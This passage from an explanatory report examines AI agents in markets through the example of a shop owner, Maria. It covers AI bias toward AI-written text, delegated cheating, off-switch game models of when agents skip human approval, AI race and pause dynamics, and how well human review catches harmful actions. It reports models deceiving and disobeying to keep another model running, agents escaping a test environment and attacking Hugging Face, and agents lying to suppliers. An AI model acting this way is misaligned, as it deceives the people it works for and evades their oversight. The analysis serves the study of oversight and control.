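A model might choose AI-written text because the text is better, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often models choose it than people do. This gap is very large for products and much smaller for papers and films. But only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The film results are also harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, and may have included different facts from the human-written summaries.

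Preferring AI-written text is different from preferring AI sellers. Maria's wholesaler could get the same advantage as an AI-run supplier by having a chatbot write her sales pitch. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using AI this way a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models.

Whether one chatbot would be enough depends on whether all models favour the same writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own text more than would be expected from that text's general appeal and the model's general preference for AI writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it could easily be zero. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are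 public.

Hiring may be different. Xu, Li and Jiang found that models screening résumés preferred those they had written themselves to those written by people or other models. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a self-preference of 68% to 88%, even after controlling for quality. A job seeker would then need to guess which model the employer used. But Żatuchin cites a test of 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality, in which eight models favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

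These results don't require loyalty to AI and may reflect a preference for familiar prose. Żatuchin also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

### Agents that protected or helped other agents

Some experiments seem to show something closer to loyalty between AI models. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, in which researchers gave seven models a task that would shut down another model. All seven acted to keep the other model running and, according to the researchers, disobeyed their instructions and used deception.

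Calling this solidarity assumes a human motive, when the odd behaviour could have other causes. A model may have learned to avoid any destructive step that it can't undo, or it may be imitating stories about machines that rescue each other. Researchers could test this by asking the same models to delete something equally valuable that isn't an AI, such as a customer database. If they resisted just as much, the behaviour would have little to do with protecting other models. Whatever the cause, Maria's agent might refuse to switch off an old pricing agent and mislead her about it.

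Other agents have risked their own success to help a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They often did this under pressure from other agents and when they had little of their budget left, and so less to lose.

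In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three reasons. Training may have made the agents agreeable and easy to persuade, they may have picked up ideas about self-sacrifice from human writing, or training may have rewarded groups for shared results. The last possibility resembles kin selection, since an agent that helps a copy of itself would share in the reward. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses and warns against assuming that the agents feel solidarity.

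These agents cooperated with each other at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is the pattern Hendrycks fears. But they didn't have to choose between helping an AI and helping a person who asked for the same thing, so the incident doesn't show that they prefer to help AIs. Agents also don't always help each other. The vending agents sabotaged their rivals, and Anthropic's three agents with conflicting instructions locked each other out of a server. In Project Swap, some agents accepted worse books so that other people could get a book. An agent's goal and situation seem to matter more than whether the other party is an AI.

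### How people treat cooperative machines

There is clearer evidence that people treat machines worse than they treat each other, at least in some countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in Japan, who played two economic games for points worth real money, with Americans from a 2021 study by Karpus and others. In one game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

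The table shows how often second players chose the equal split after the first player had trusted them.

| Country | Human first player | AI first player |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

Fear of being cheated can't explain the American result, because the second player chose after the AI had cooperated. Americans who exploited the AI also reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. In Japan, the difference between human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with humans 49% of the time and with AI 36% of the time, while the two rates in Japan were almost identical.

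Exploiting machines could make them less cooperative. An AI first player maximising its own points should trust a person only if the chance of an equal split is above 30/70, or about 43%. Trusting the Japanese players would earn it 39 points on average, but trusting the Americans would earn it only 24, so with Americans it should end the game and take 30. The Americans would then also get 30 points, rather than the 70 or more they would get if trusted.

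Something similar could happen in a shop. If Maria's agent gives refunds without asking for proof and some customers abuse this, she may switch to an agent that requires every customer to send photographs and return the item. Competition would make her switch sooner, because David's shop may already have a stricter agent and lower costs. Honest customers would then get worse service because others abused the refunds.

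*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments that found people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. It also cites work by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a person.

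But people may be selfish towards machines partly because they think it harms nobody. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, generosity mostly disappeared when the machine's earnings went to nobody or to the machine itself. A shop's agent is different because Maria pays for every false refund. Reminding customers that she pays might reduce cheating, but the belief that nobody is harmed wouldn't explain why the Japanese players shared with an AI and so many Americans didn't.

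### Does it matter whether people know?

In a 2019 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots could get people to cooperate more than human partners did, as long as people believed the bots were human. The advantage disappeared when the researchers told people they were playing with bots. Requiring agents to identify themselves could therefore reduce cooperation, even if people have a good claim to know whether they are dealing with one.

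Those bots were not language models, and neither was the AI in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, which cooperated as often as earlier human players. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* used a language model in several economic games. People who didn't know whether they faced a person or the model scored 0.71 on an index of payoffs, and people who knew they faced a person scored 0.69. The difference was not statistically significant, so not knowing did no clear harm. None of these experiments used the agents of late 2026, which can argue, apologise and bargain at length. People might find these agents harder to exploit or treat them more like people.

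People and machines can also fail to cooperate through miscoordination, without either trying to exploit the other. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, had pairs share resources in a game where the most efficient arrangement was also risky. When they could communicate, pairs of people and pairs of machines usually found that arrangement. Without communication, pairs of machines still often found it, while pairs of people settled for a safer, less efficient one. Mixed pairs frequently failed to cooperate at all, apparently because people and machines handled risk differently. Giving Maria's customers an easy way to talk to her agent may therefore prevent more of these failures than making the agent kinder.

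### Do people cheat more when AI acts for them?

Besides cheating machines, people risk using them to cheat others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch ten die rolls on a screen. Participants earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, gave almost the same results.

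| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that cheating feels less dishonest when people give a program vague instructions. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, without spelling out the lie as they would in a rule like "if the die shows 2, report 6". Maria is in a similar position if she tells her agent to earn as much as it can and doesn't ask how.

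The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. With the training examples, there were only three sets, one of them honest, so the chance was 33%. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

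People who gave instructions in ordinary language asked for dishonesty about 25% of the time, and no more often from an AI than from a human assistant. In a second task, participants reported income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of this income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Of every 100 requests for outright cheating, human agents carried out about 25 to 40, even though they were paid to comply. The AI models carried out about 60 in the tax task and 95 in the die task. So AI could increase cheating even if people's requests stayed the same. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and current models may refuse more often. However, several of the vending agents from 2026 lied to suppliers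 without being asked.

General reminders about fairness did little to stop most of these models from cheating. A direct ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's own instructions. The ban would help a user who wants an honest agent, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it. A company that provides agents could add the ban automatically, but would need a separate one for each kind of cheating.

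The participants had no competitors, so competition didn't cause their dishonesty. But in another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. Shop owners who chose the same way would add to the selection pressure for dishonesty.

### When delegation and bots help groups

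Delegation can also help people keep to a plan that benefits everyone. Fernández Domingos and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group 40 tokens. In each of ten rounds, a member could pay 0, 2 or 4 tokens into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose everything. The group would reach the target if all six members paid 2 tokens every round, but each member could save money by letting the others pay.

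| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents that participants had chosen | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants had customised | 7 of 8 |
| People and agents together | 11 of 16 |

An agent follows its owner's plan even when the owner would be tempted to stop paying, or would want to punish others for not paying. This may be why groups did better when they delegated. However, there were so few groups that, if delegating made no difference, an advantage at least as large as 13 of 15 against 8 of 12 would still occur by chance about one time in five. Payoffs also varied more among people who delegated.

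Groups that mixed people and AI agents did no better than groups of people, even though the agents came from customised groups that had succeeded. Participants also wrongly believed that the agents contributed less than people did.

These results are compatible with those of Köbis and colleagues because the tasks differed. In the die task, people could earn more by lying regardless of what others did, and delegating to the program let them avoid stating the lie themselves. In the group task, people risked losing their own money if too few members paid, so it was useful to commit to a plan in advance. Delegation seems most likely to help when people want the group to succeed but might give in to temptation later.

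Bots can also increase cooperation without making decisions for anyone. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis found in 2020 that bots could do this in groups of people by changing who was connected to whom, which gives people more chances to stop dealing with those who take advantage of them. A shopping platform could do something similar by steering customers away from shops that broke promises, whether people or AI ran them.

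### How a preference for AI could cost people trade

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle at the same price. One owner writes her own description, and the other uses GPT-4. If buyers behave as they did in the product experiment, AI buyers choose the GPT-4 description 89% of the time and human buyers 36%. The table shows how the first owner's share of sales would fall as AI agents made more of the purchases.

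| Purchases made by AI agents | Sales of the shop with the human description |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 16% |

At the current share of purchases made by AI agents, the owner would do better to write her own description. She would start to fall behind only when that share reached about a quarter. Even then, she could recover her sales by switching to an AI-written description, so her only lasting cost might be paying for a chatbot.

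People would lose much more if the best writing models were available only to AI-run firms, or if AI buyers also favoured AI sellers for reasons other than their prose. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which AI-run firms gradually come to deal mostly with each other, as in Critch's production web. Lost sales would leave people with less money to invest and fewer business contacts, making later sales harder to win.

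Competition might reduce this bias. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate make less profit, because they pass over good workers whom less biased rivals can hire. But a biased agent loses nothing when it chooses between identical kettles at the same price. Its owner has a reason to replace it only if it refuses a lower price from a human seller. If all the available models have the same bias, as Żatuchin found for these five, replacing one with another may not help.

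The size of the discount needed to win back an AI buyer therefore matters more than how often a model prefers AI text when two offers are otherwise equal. Suppose a wholesaler makes $1 of profit on a $20 kettle that is just as good as her rival's. She keeps 90% of that profit if a ten-cent discount is enough, but earns nothing if she has to take off a dollar.

Nobody seems to have measured this discount, or the sales people lose to such a bias, in a working market. Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between descriptions, with no money at stake. Xu, Li and Jiang came closer by simulating hiring in 24 occupations, but a simulation can't show whether biased employers would lose business to others. A shopping platform could test this by varying the price, the author of the description and whether an AI runs the shop, and comparing what human and AI buyers choose. If AI buyers favoured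 AI-run shops even when the price and description were the same, a human seller couldn't overcome the bias by having a chatbot write the description.

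## Does competition make it costly for AI agents to wait for human approval?

Maria's agent might buy from an AI-run supplier because it answers at once, while a human wholesaler takes until the afternoon. The same pressure for speed could lead the agent to bypass Maria. Suppose a wholesaler offers 500 kettles at half price to the first shop that replies. Maria's agent needs her approval for large orders, and she is at the dentist. If David's agent can order without asking, David gets the kettles. If Maria's agent also ordered without asking, she would have no chance to judge the order, whether or not she would have judged it well.

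### Why an unsure agent gains by waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can take an action, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what *u* is.

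Suppose Maria's agent thinks the order has a 60% chance of gaining her $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing her $1,000. If it orders without asking, she gains $200 on average. If it asks, and Maria knows whether she can sell the kettles, she approves the order only if she can sell them and gains $600 on average. Asking gains her $400 more on average because it removes the 40% chance of losing $1,000.

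If the human never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But an agent that is certain about *u* learns nothing by asking, and a human who makes mistakes may block a good action or approve a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

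Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the balance lies. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *µ* and standard deviation *σ*, so a larger *σ* means more uncertainty. The human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*)), where *e* is about 2.718 and *β* measures how error-prone she is. When *β* is close to zero she almost never errs, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

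|*µ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

If *σ* and *β* are both $1,000, Maria approves an order that would earn her $1,000 about 73% of the time, and one that would lose her $1,000 about 27% of the time. The threshold is $500, so the agent asks first if it expects to earn her $480 and goes ahead if it expects to earn her $520. If the agent becomes twice as certain, the threshold falls to $125. If Maria instead becomes half as error-prone, it rises to $1,000. An agent that gets better at predicting what is good for Maria therefore has less reason to ask, unless her decisions improve too.

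The formula assumes that waiting costs nothing, but competition can make waiting cost money. In this example, asking is worth about $200 when the agent expects the order to break even, but only about $7 when it expects to earn $480. If the risk of David's agent taking the kettles in the meantime costs Maria $50 on average, her agent should still ask in the first case but not in the second. The agent is still loyal to Maria when it doesn't ask, because it is doing what it thinks will make her the most money.

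The model also assumes that the agent wants what Maria wants. Andon Labs told its vending agents that it would judge them only on their bank balance. An agent with that goal has a reason to ask Maria only if she knows something about profit that it doesn't, so it gains nothing by hearing that she finds an order dishonest.

Developers could try to make agents ask for approval more often by making them less sure of themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that agents less certain than their evidence justified deferred more but produced less value. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. This is one reason agents that defer might do worse, as the earlier calculation of how fast they could disappear assumed. A shop owner comparing profits might pick the more confident agent without noticing that it asks less.

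### When two agents would each wait alone

A rival can make waiting risky even if both sides would prefer to wait. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can respond immediately or wait for its own government's approval. The table gives the payoffs, with country A first.

| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
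| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **A acts** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both systems wait, the governments can agree on a joint response. If only one acts, it secures its own country's infrastructure and leaves the other country worse off. If both act, their responses interfere with each other. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, because waiting would then be worth 5 and acting 4.

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both systems wait and one where both act. If both wait, a system that switches to acting lowers its payoff from 6 to 4. If both act, a system that switches to waiting lowers its payoff from 3 to 2. When one waits and the other acts, the outcome isn't stable, because either system would do better by switching.

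Let *p* be the chance that the rival acts. Acting gives an average of 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − *p*. Waiting gives 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*. Acting is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has even one equilibrium in which an agent does better by acting or switching off than by waiting. The two systems meet this definition, but the label overstates the danger. Waiting gives both countries their best result and is also the safer choice under uncertainty. A system that thought its rival equally likely to act or wait would get 4 on average by waiting and 3.5 by acting. The example shows that agents that would wait alone might not wait when paired, but they fail to wait only if each strongly suspects that the other won't. That could happen if developers on both sides assume the worst about their rivals.

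Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. It differs from the delivery-date game, in which cheating gave a shop a higher payoff whatever the other shop did. But a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for acting while the rival waits is high enough. Only that payoff changes in the next table.

| Payoff for acting while the rival waits | Acting is better if the chance that the rival acts is above |
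|---|---|
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 33% |
| 5.9 | 9% |
| More than 6 | Acting is always better |

As the payoff for acting while the rival waits approaches 6, even a slight suspicion that the rival will act makes acting worthwhile. Above 6, both sides waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Acting also becomes worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion if waiting while the rival acts has a worse payoff. If a country gets 0 instead of 2 in that case, the chance of the rival acting only has to exceed 40%, rather than 67%, for acting to be worthwhile. The example of the half-price kettles is probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because the first shop to reply gets all of them.

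### Agents that work for the same person

Agrawal and colleagues offer the two countries only as an illustration. Their proofs cover agents that answer to one human and all receive the same payoff, so the agents aren't rivals. In the published paper's example, a marketing manager oversees two agents that each run an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn $480 and the other's to lose $480. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 40% of the first campaign's result plus 60% of the second's.

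With the same *σ* and *β* as before, if the other campaign were cancelled, each agent would ask the manager before launching. When both campaigns are available, the only equilibrium (leaving aside random choices) is for both agents to launch without asking. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, and the agent expects that to lose money. If the second agent has launched, the first expects the firm to lose $100 if it launches too and $180 if it asks.

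Both agents want the firm to do well, and they skip the manager because they disagree about which campaign is good. So if groups of agents stop asking for approval in an experiment, researchers can't attribute this to competition until they have ruled out this kind of disagreement.

If the combined result of the two campaigns is just the sum of their separate results, agents that would ask for approval when alone will also ask when there are two of them. Even a small interaction between the campaigns can change this. Suppose an agent expects its campaign to earn $400, which is below the $500 threshold, so it would ask. If running both campaigns brings in an extra $150 and the other agent has already launched, the agent expects to add $550 and doesn't ask. In general, once another agent has acted, an agent waits only if the value it would add passes the single-agent test.

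An owner might therefore give agents jobs that affect each other as little as possible. Letting agents talk could also help, because in the model they choose at the same time without communicating. The two advertising agents might stop trying to pre-empt the manager if they compared their evidence and found that one of them was wrong.

### How a race reduces safety

AI companies face a similar choice about how long to test a model before using or releasing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *k* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability equal to the team's *s*. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which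 is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *E* to each loser, where *E* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *k*, and winning instead of losing is worth *sE*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and loss balance when

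*s* = *k*/(*En*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More competitors make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous.

If every team knows every team's ability, the most able team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *E*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team could overtake only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose. The table shows the chance of disaster when *k* is 1.

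| Teams | Enmity (*E*) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because most races are close. With two teams and full enmity, the average lead is a third, so the winner's safety averages one third, compared with one half without the information. A team that learned it was ahead by 0.8 could be 80% safe, but a lead that large occurs only 4% of the time. AI Impacts suggested that better information could ease an arms race. In this model, it does so when a team learns it is far ahead, but not on average.

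There are exceptions when each team knows only its own ability. If ability matters much more than haste (*k* = 5) and *E* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Letting teams know each other's ability can also lower the risk, from 56% to 42% with two teams, *k* at 1 and *E* at 0.5.

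These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, and there are no customers or regulators to punish carelessness, as there are in the airline market. The model fits best where one company could gain a decisive lead before anyone could punish it for carelessness.

### Have companies cut reviews to keep up?

People inside AI companies say they feel this pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). In the text, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the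 pace of AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement is good evidence of pressure but doesn't show that any company skipped a test. More direct evidence might come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a web page with no named author, reports that Anthropic dropped the policy's core pledge in February 2026 and links this to rivalry between the companies. But a company can drop a pledge without cutting a review, and it may have reasons other than rivalry for dropping the pledge.

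Some companies have stopped work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI said it was pausing for a second time after agents again escaped from a test environment, according to a Fortune headline. Both pauses followed an incident, so they don't show whether a company would stop early enough to prevent one.

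A company that paused for a long time could fall behind its rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a finding by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If one company stopped for six months while its rivals kept up that pace, the rivals' models could end up handling tasks nearly three times as long. No company paused after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause.

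Companies' records could provide better evidence. If a company tested its models for fewer days when a rival was about to release one than at other times, competition would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to allow for improvements in testing, which can make a review faster without making it worse.

### Agreements, auditors and shared deadlines

The right remedy depends on which game the companies are playing. In the two-country game, a believable promise to wait is enough, because neither side gains by breaking it. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios describes, someone would have to catch and punish those who break the promise. If acting first is worth 8 and a country loses 5 when caught, waiting is an equilibrium only if the chance of being caught is at least 40%.

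In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to DigiconAsia, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared the problem to arms control and said a meaningful pause would need major companies in several countries to take part. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. In one version, each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when to pause.

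A shared deadline can remove the reward for speed without punishing anyone. If the wholesaler accepted requests until five o'clock and then divided the kettles among the shops that wanted them, Maria's agent could wait for her to return from the dentist. But the deadline has to cover every serious competitor. Similarly, Amodei thinks a slowdown by democracies can last only as long as their lead over Chinese developers.

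Other critics distrust the companies proposing to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise see the proposal as an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or as an election ploy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. An outside auditor that the companies couldn't choose or dismiss would address part of this objection.

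### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Rivals that agree to wait may break the laws that forbid price-fixing. On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

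The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also cite the July statement, which describes why no company can slow down alone, as an early sign of coordination.

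The legal risk depends largely on whether public support for an essay amounts to an agreement. The chief executives had not settled what "slow" would mean, and two shops that merely watch and match each other's prices probably don't break the law. A formal pause would be riskier because, as Felstead explains, American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might reject safety as a defence, as the US Supreme Court did when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

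The legal risk also depends on the design of the pause. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if they all sign up with one auditor, and the most if they make a formal agreement. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause easier to trust, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement. A company that lost in court could have to pay three times the damages.

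Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said that companies don't need to wait for one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set danger levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

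Maria and David could face a small version of the same problem if they agreed that their agents would wait an hour for human approval before changing any price. The delay would help them catch mistakes, but it would also hold up price cuts, and a court might see it as an agreement not to compete. If a regulator required every shop to wait an hour, neither owner would lose sales to a faster rival, and they wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

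## How much human involvement is enough to act as a check?

A rule that makes every shop wait an hour before changing a price protects customers only if somebody checks the change during that hour. Maria could approve every decision her agent makes, review a sample of decisions afterwards, answer questions when the agent asks, or set rules in advance and punish breaches.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and Maria needs a minute to judge each one. Approving them all would take nearly 17 hours, while reviewing 50 would take 50 minutes. Answering questions might take five minutes or a whole evening, depending on the agent. Rules take time to write but little of her time afterwards until somebody breaks them. If the quicker options work, Maria can supervise her agent and still keep up with a rival who doesn't.

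### How many decisions does Maria need to review?

Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are harmful, such as false claims that kettles arrived broken. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one harmful decision is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

The chance of seeing at least one harmful decision is about 39% for a sample of 50 and 95% for a sample of 300. Maria could reach 300 by reviewing 50 decisions a week for six weeks, though her wholesaler would keep paying false claims in the meantime. For a rarer harm, such as one in 10,000 decisions, she would need to review about 30,000 for the same 95% chance, and her agent would take seven months to make that many.

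Even a good sample misses most of the harmful decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 would be harmful, and a sample of 300 would include about three of them. Maria would learn that she had a problem, but she would still have to find the other 97 cases and correct the cause. Reviewing decisions afterwards is also too late for any that can't be undone.

The formula also assumes that harmful decisions occur independently, which may not be true of identical agents. Suppose 300 shops use copies of one agent. The copies behave well on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day every decision they make is harmful. The long-run rate is still 1%, but an inspector who checks one decision from each shop on a single day has only a 1% chance of finding any harm. Checking one shop a day for 300 days would bring the chance back to 95%, if the bad days fall at random. Copies also make inspection easier in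 one way, because an inspector who finds a shared flaw in one shop knows about it in all of them.

### How often does an inspector need to catch cheating?

An inspector can deter cheating without seeing most of it if the penalty is large enough. Suppose cutting a corner gains a shop $1,000 and getting caught costs it $50,000. Checking 2% of cases makes the average penalty $1,000, which cancels the gain, so checking slightly more than 2% makes honesty more profitable.

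Competition can raise the share of cases an inspector has to check. In the delivery-date game, a shop gained $2,000 a week by giving false dates while its rival was honest, so with the same $50,000 penalty, an inspector would have to check just over 4% of cases to deter it. Competition can also weaken the penalty by leaving shops with little money. A shop that owns only $10,000 can't lose $50,000, so an inspector would have to check more than 10% of cases to deter it from a $1,000 gain.

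The penalty also has to fall on someone who responds to it. A fine on Maria's shop works if she changes the agent or its instructions, or if the agent itself takes the fine into account. But an agent that aims only to maximise its balance after a year, like the vending agents, has no reason to avoid a fine that arrives in the thirteenth month. Shutting down dishonest agents avoids this problem, but inspectors still have to recognise them.

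### Do people notice a harmful action?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

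Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

The table applies these detection rates to the two earlier calculations.

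| Share of harmful decisions the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding harm in 50 decisions | Chance in 300 decisions | Share of cases to check to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 95% | 2% |
| 89% | 36% | 93% | 2.2% |
| 13.6% | 7% | 34% | 15% |
| 5% | 2% | 14% | 40% |

The lower rows may be too pessimistic for Maria. The testers approved commands while doing other work, in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who sits down to review 50 past orders may pay more attention.

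Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer the automated check, since business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. But its data from real use also support the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which kind of approval to use, and the two groups may have done different work.

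Adding a person to the automated check would have helped little. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Two reviewers who find the same cases difficult add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

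Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual commands. They may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that Maria might do better to approve a weekly buying plan than 1,000 separate orders. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does it work to step in only when needed?

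People who use agents regularly tend to give them more freedom. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study. The study, reposted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the difference partly to growing trust and partly to users changing default settings that didn't suit them.

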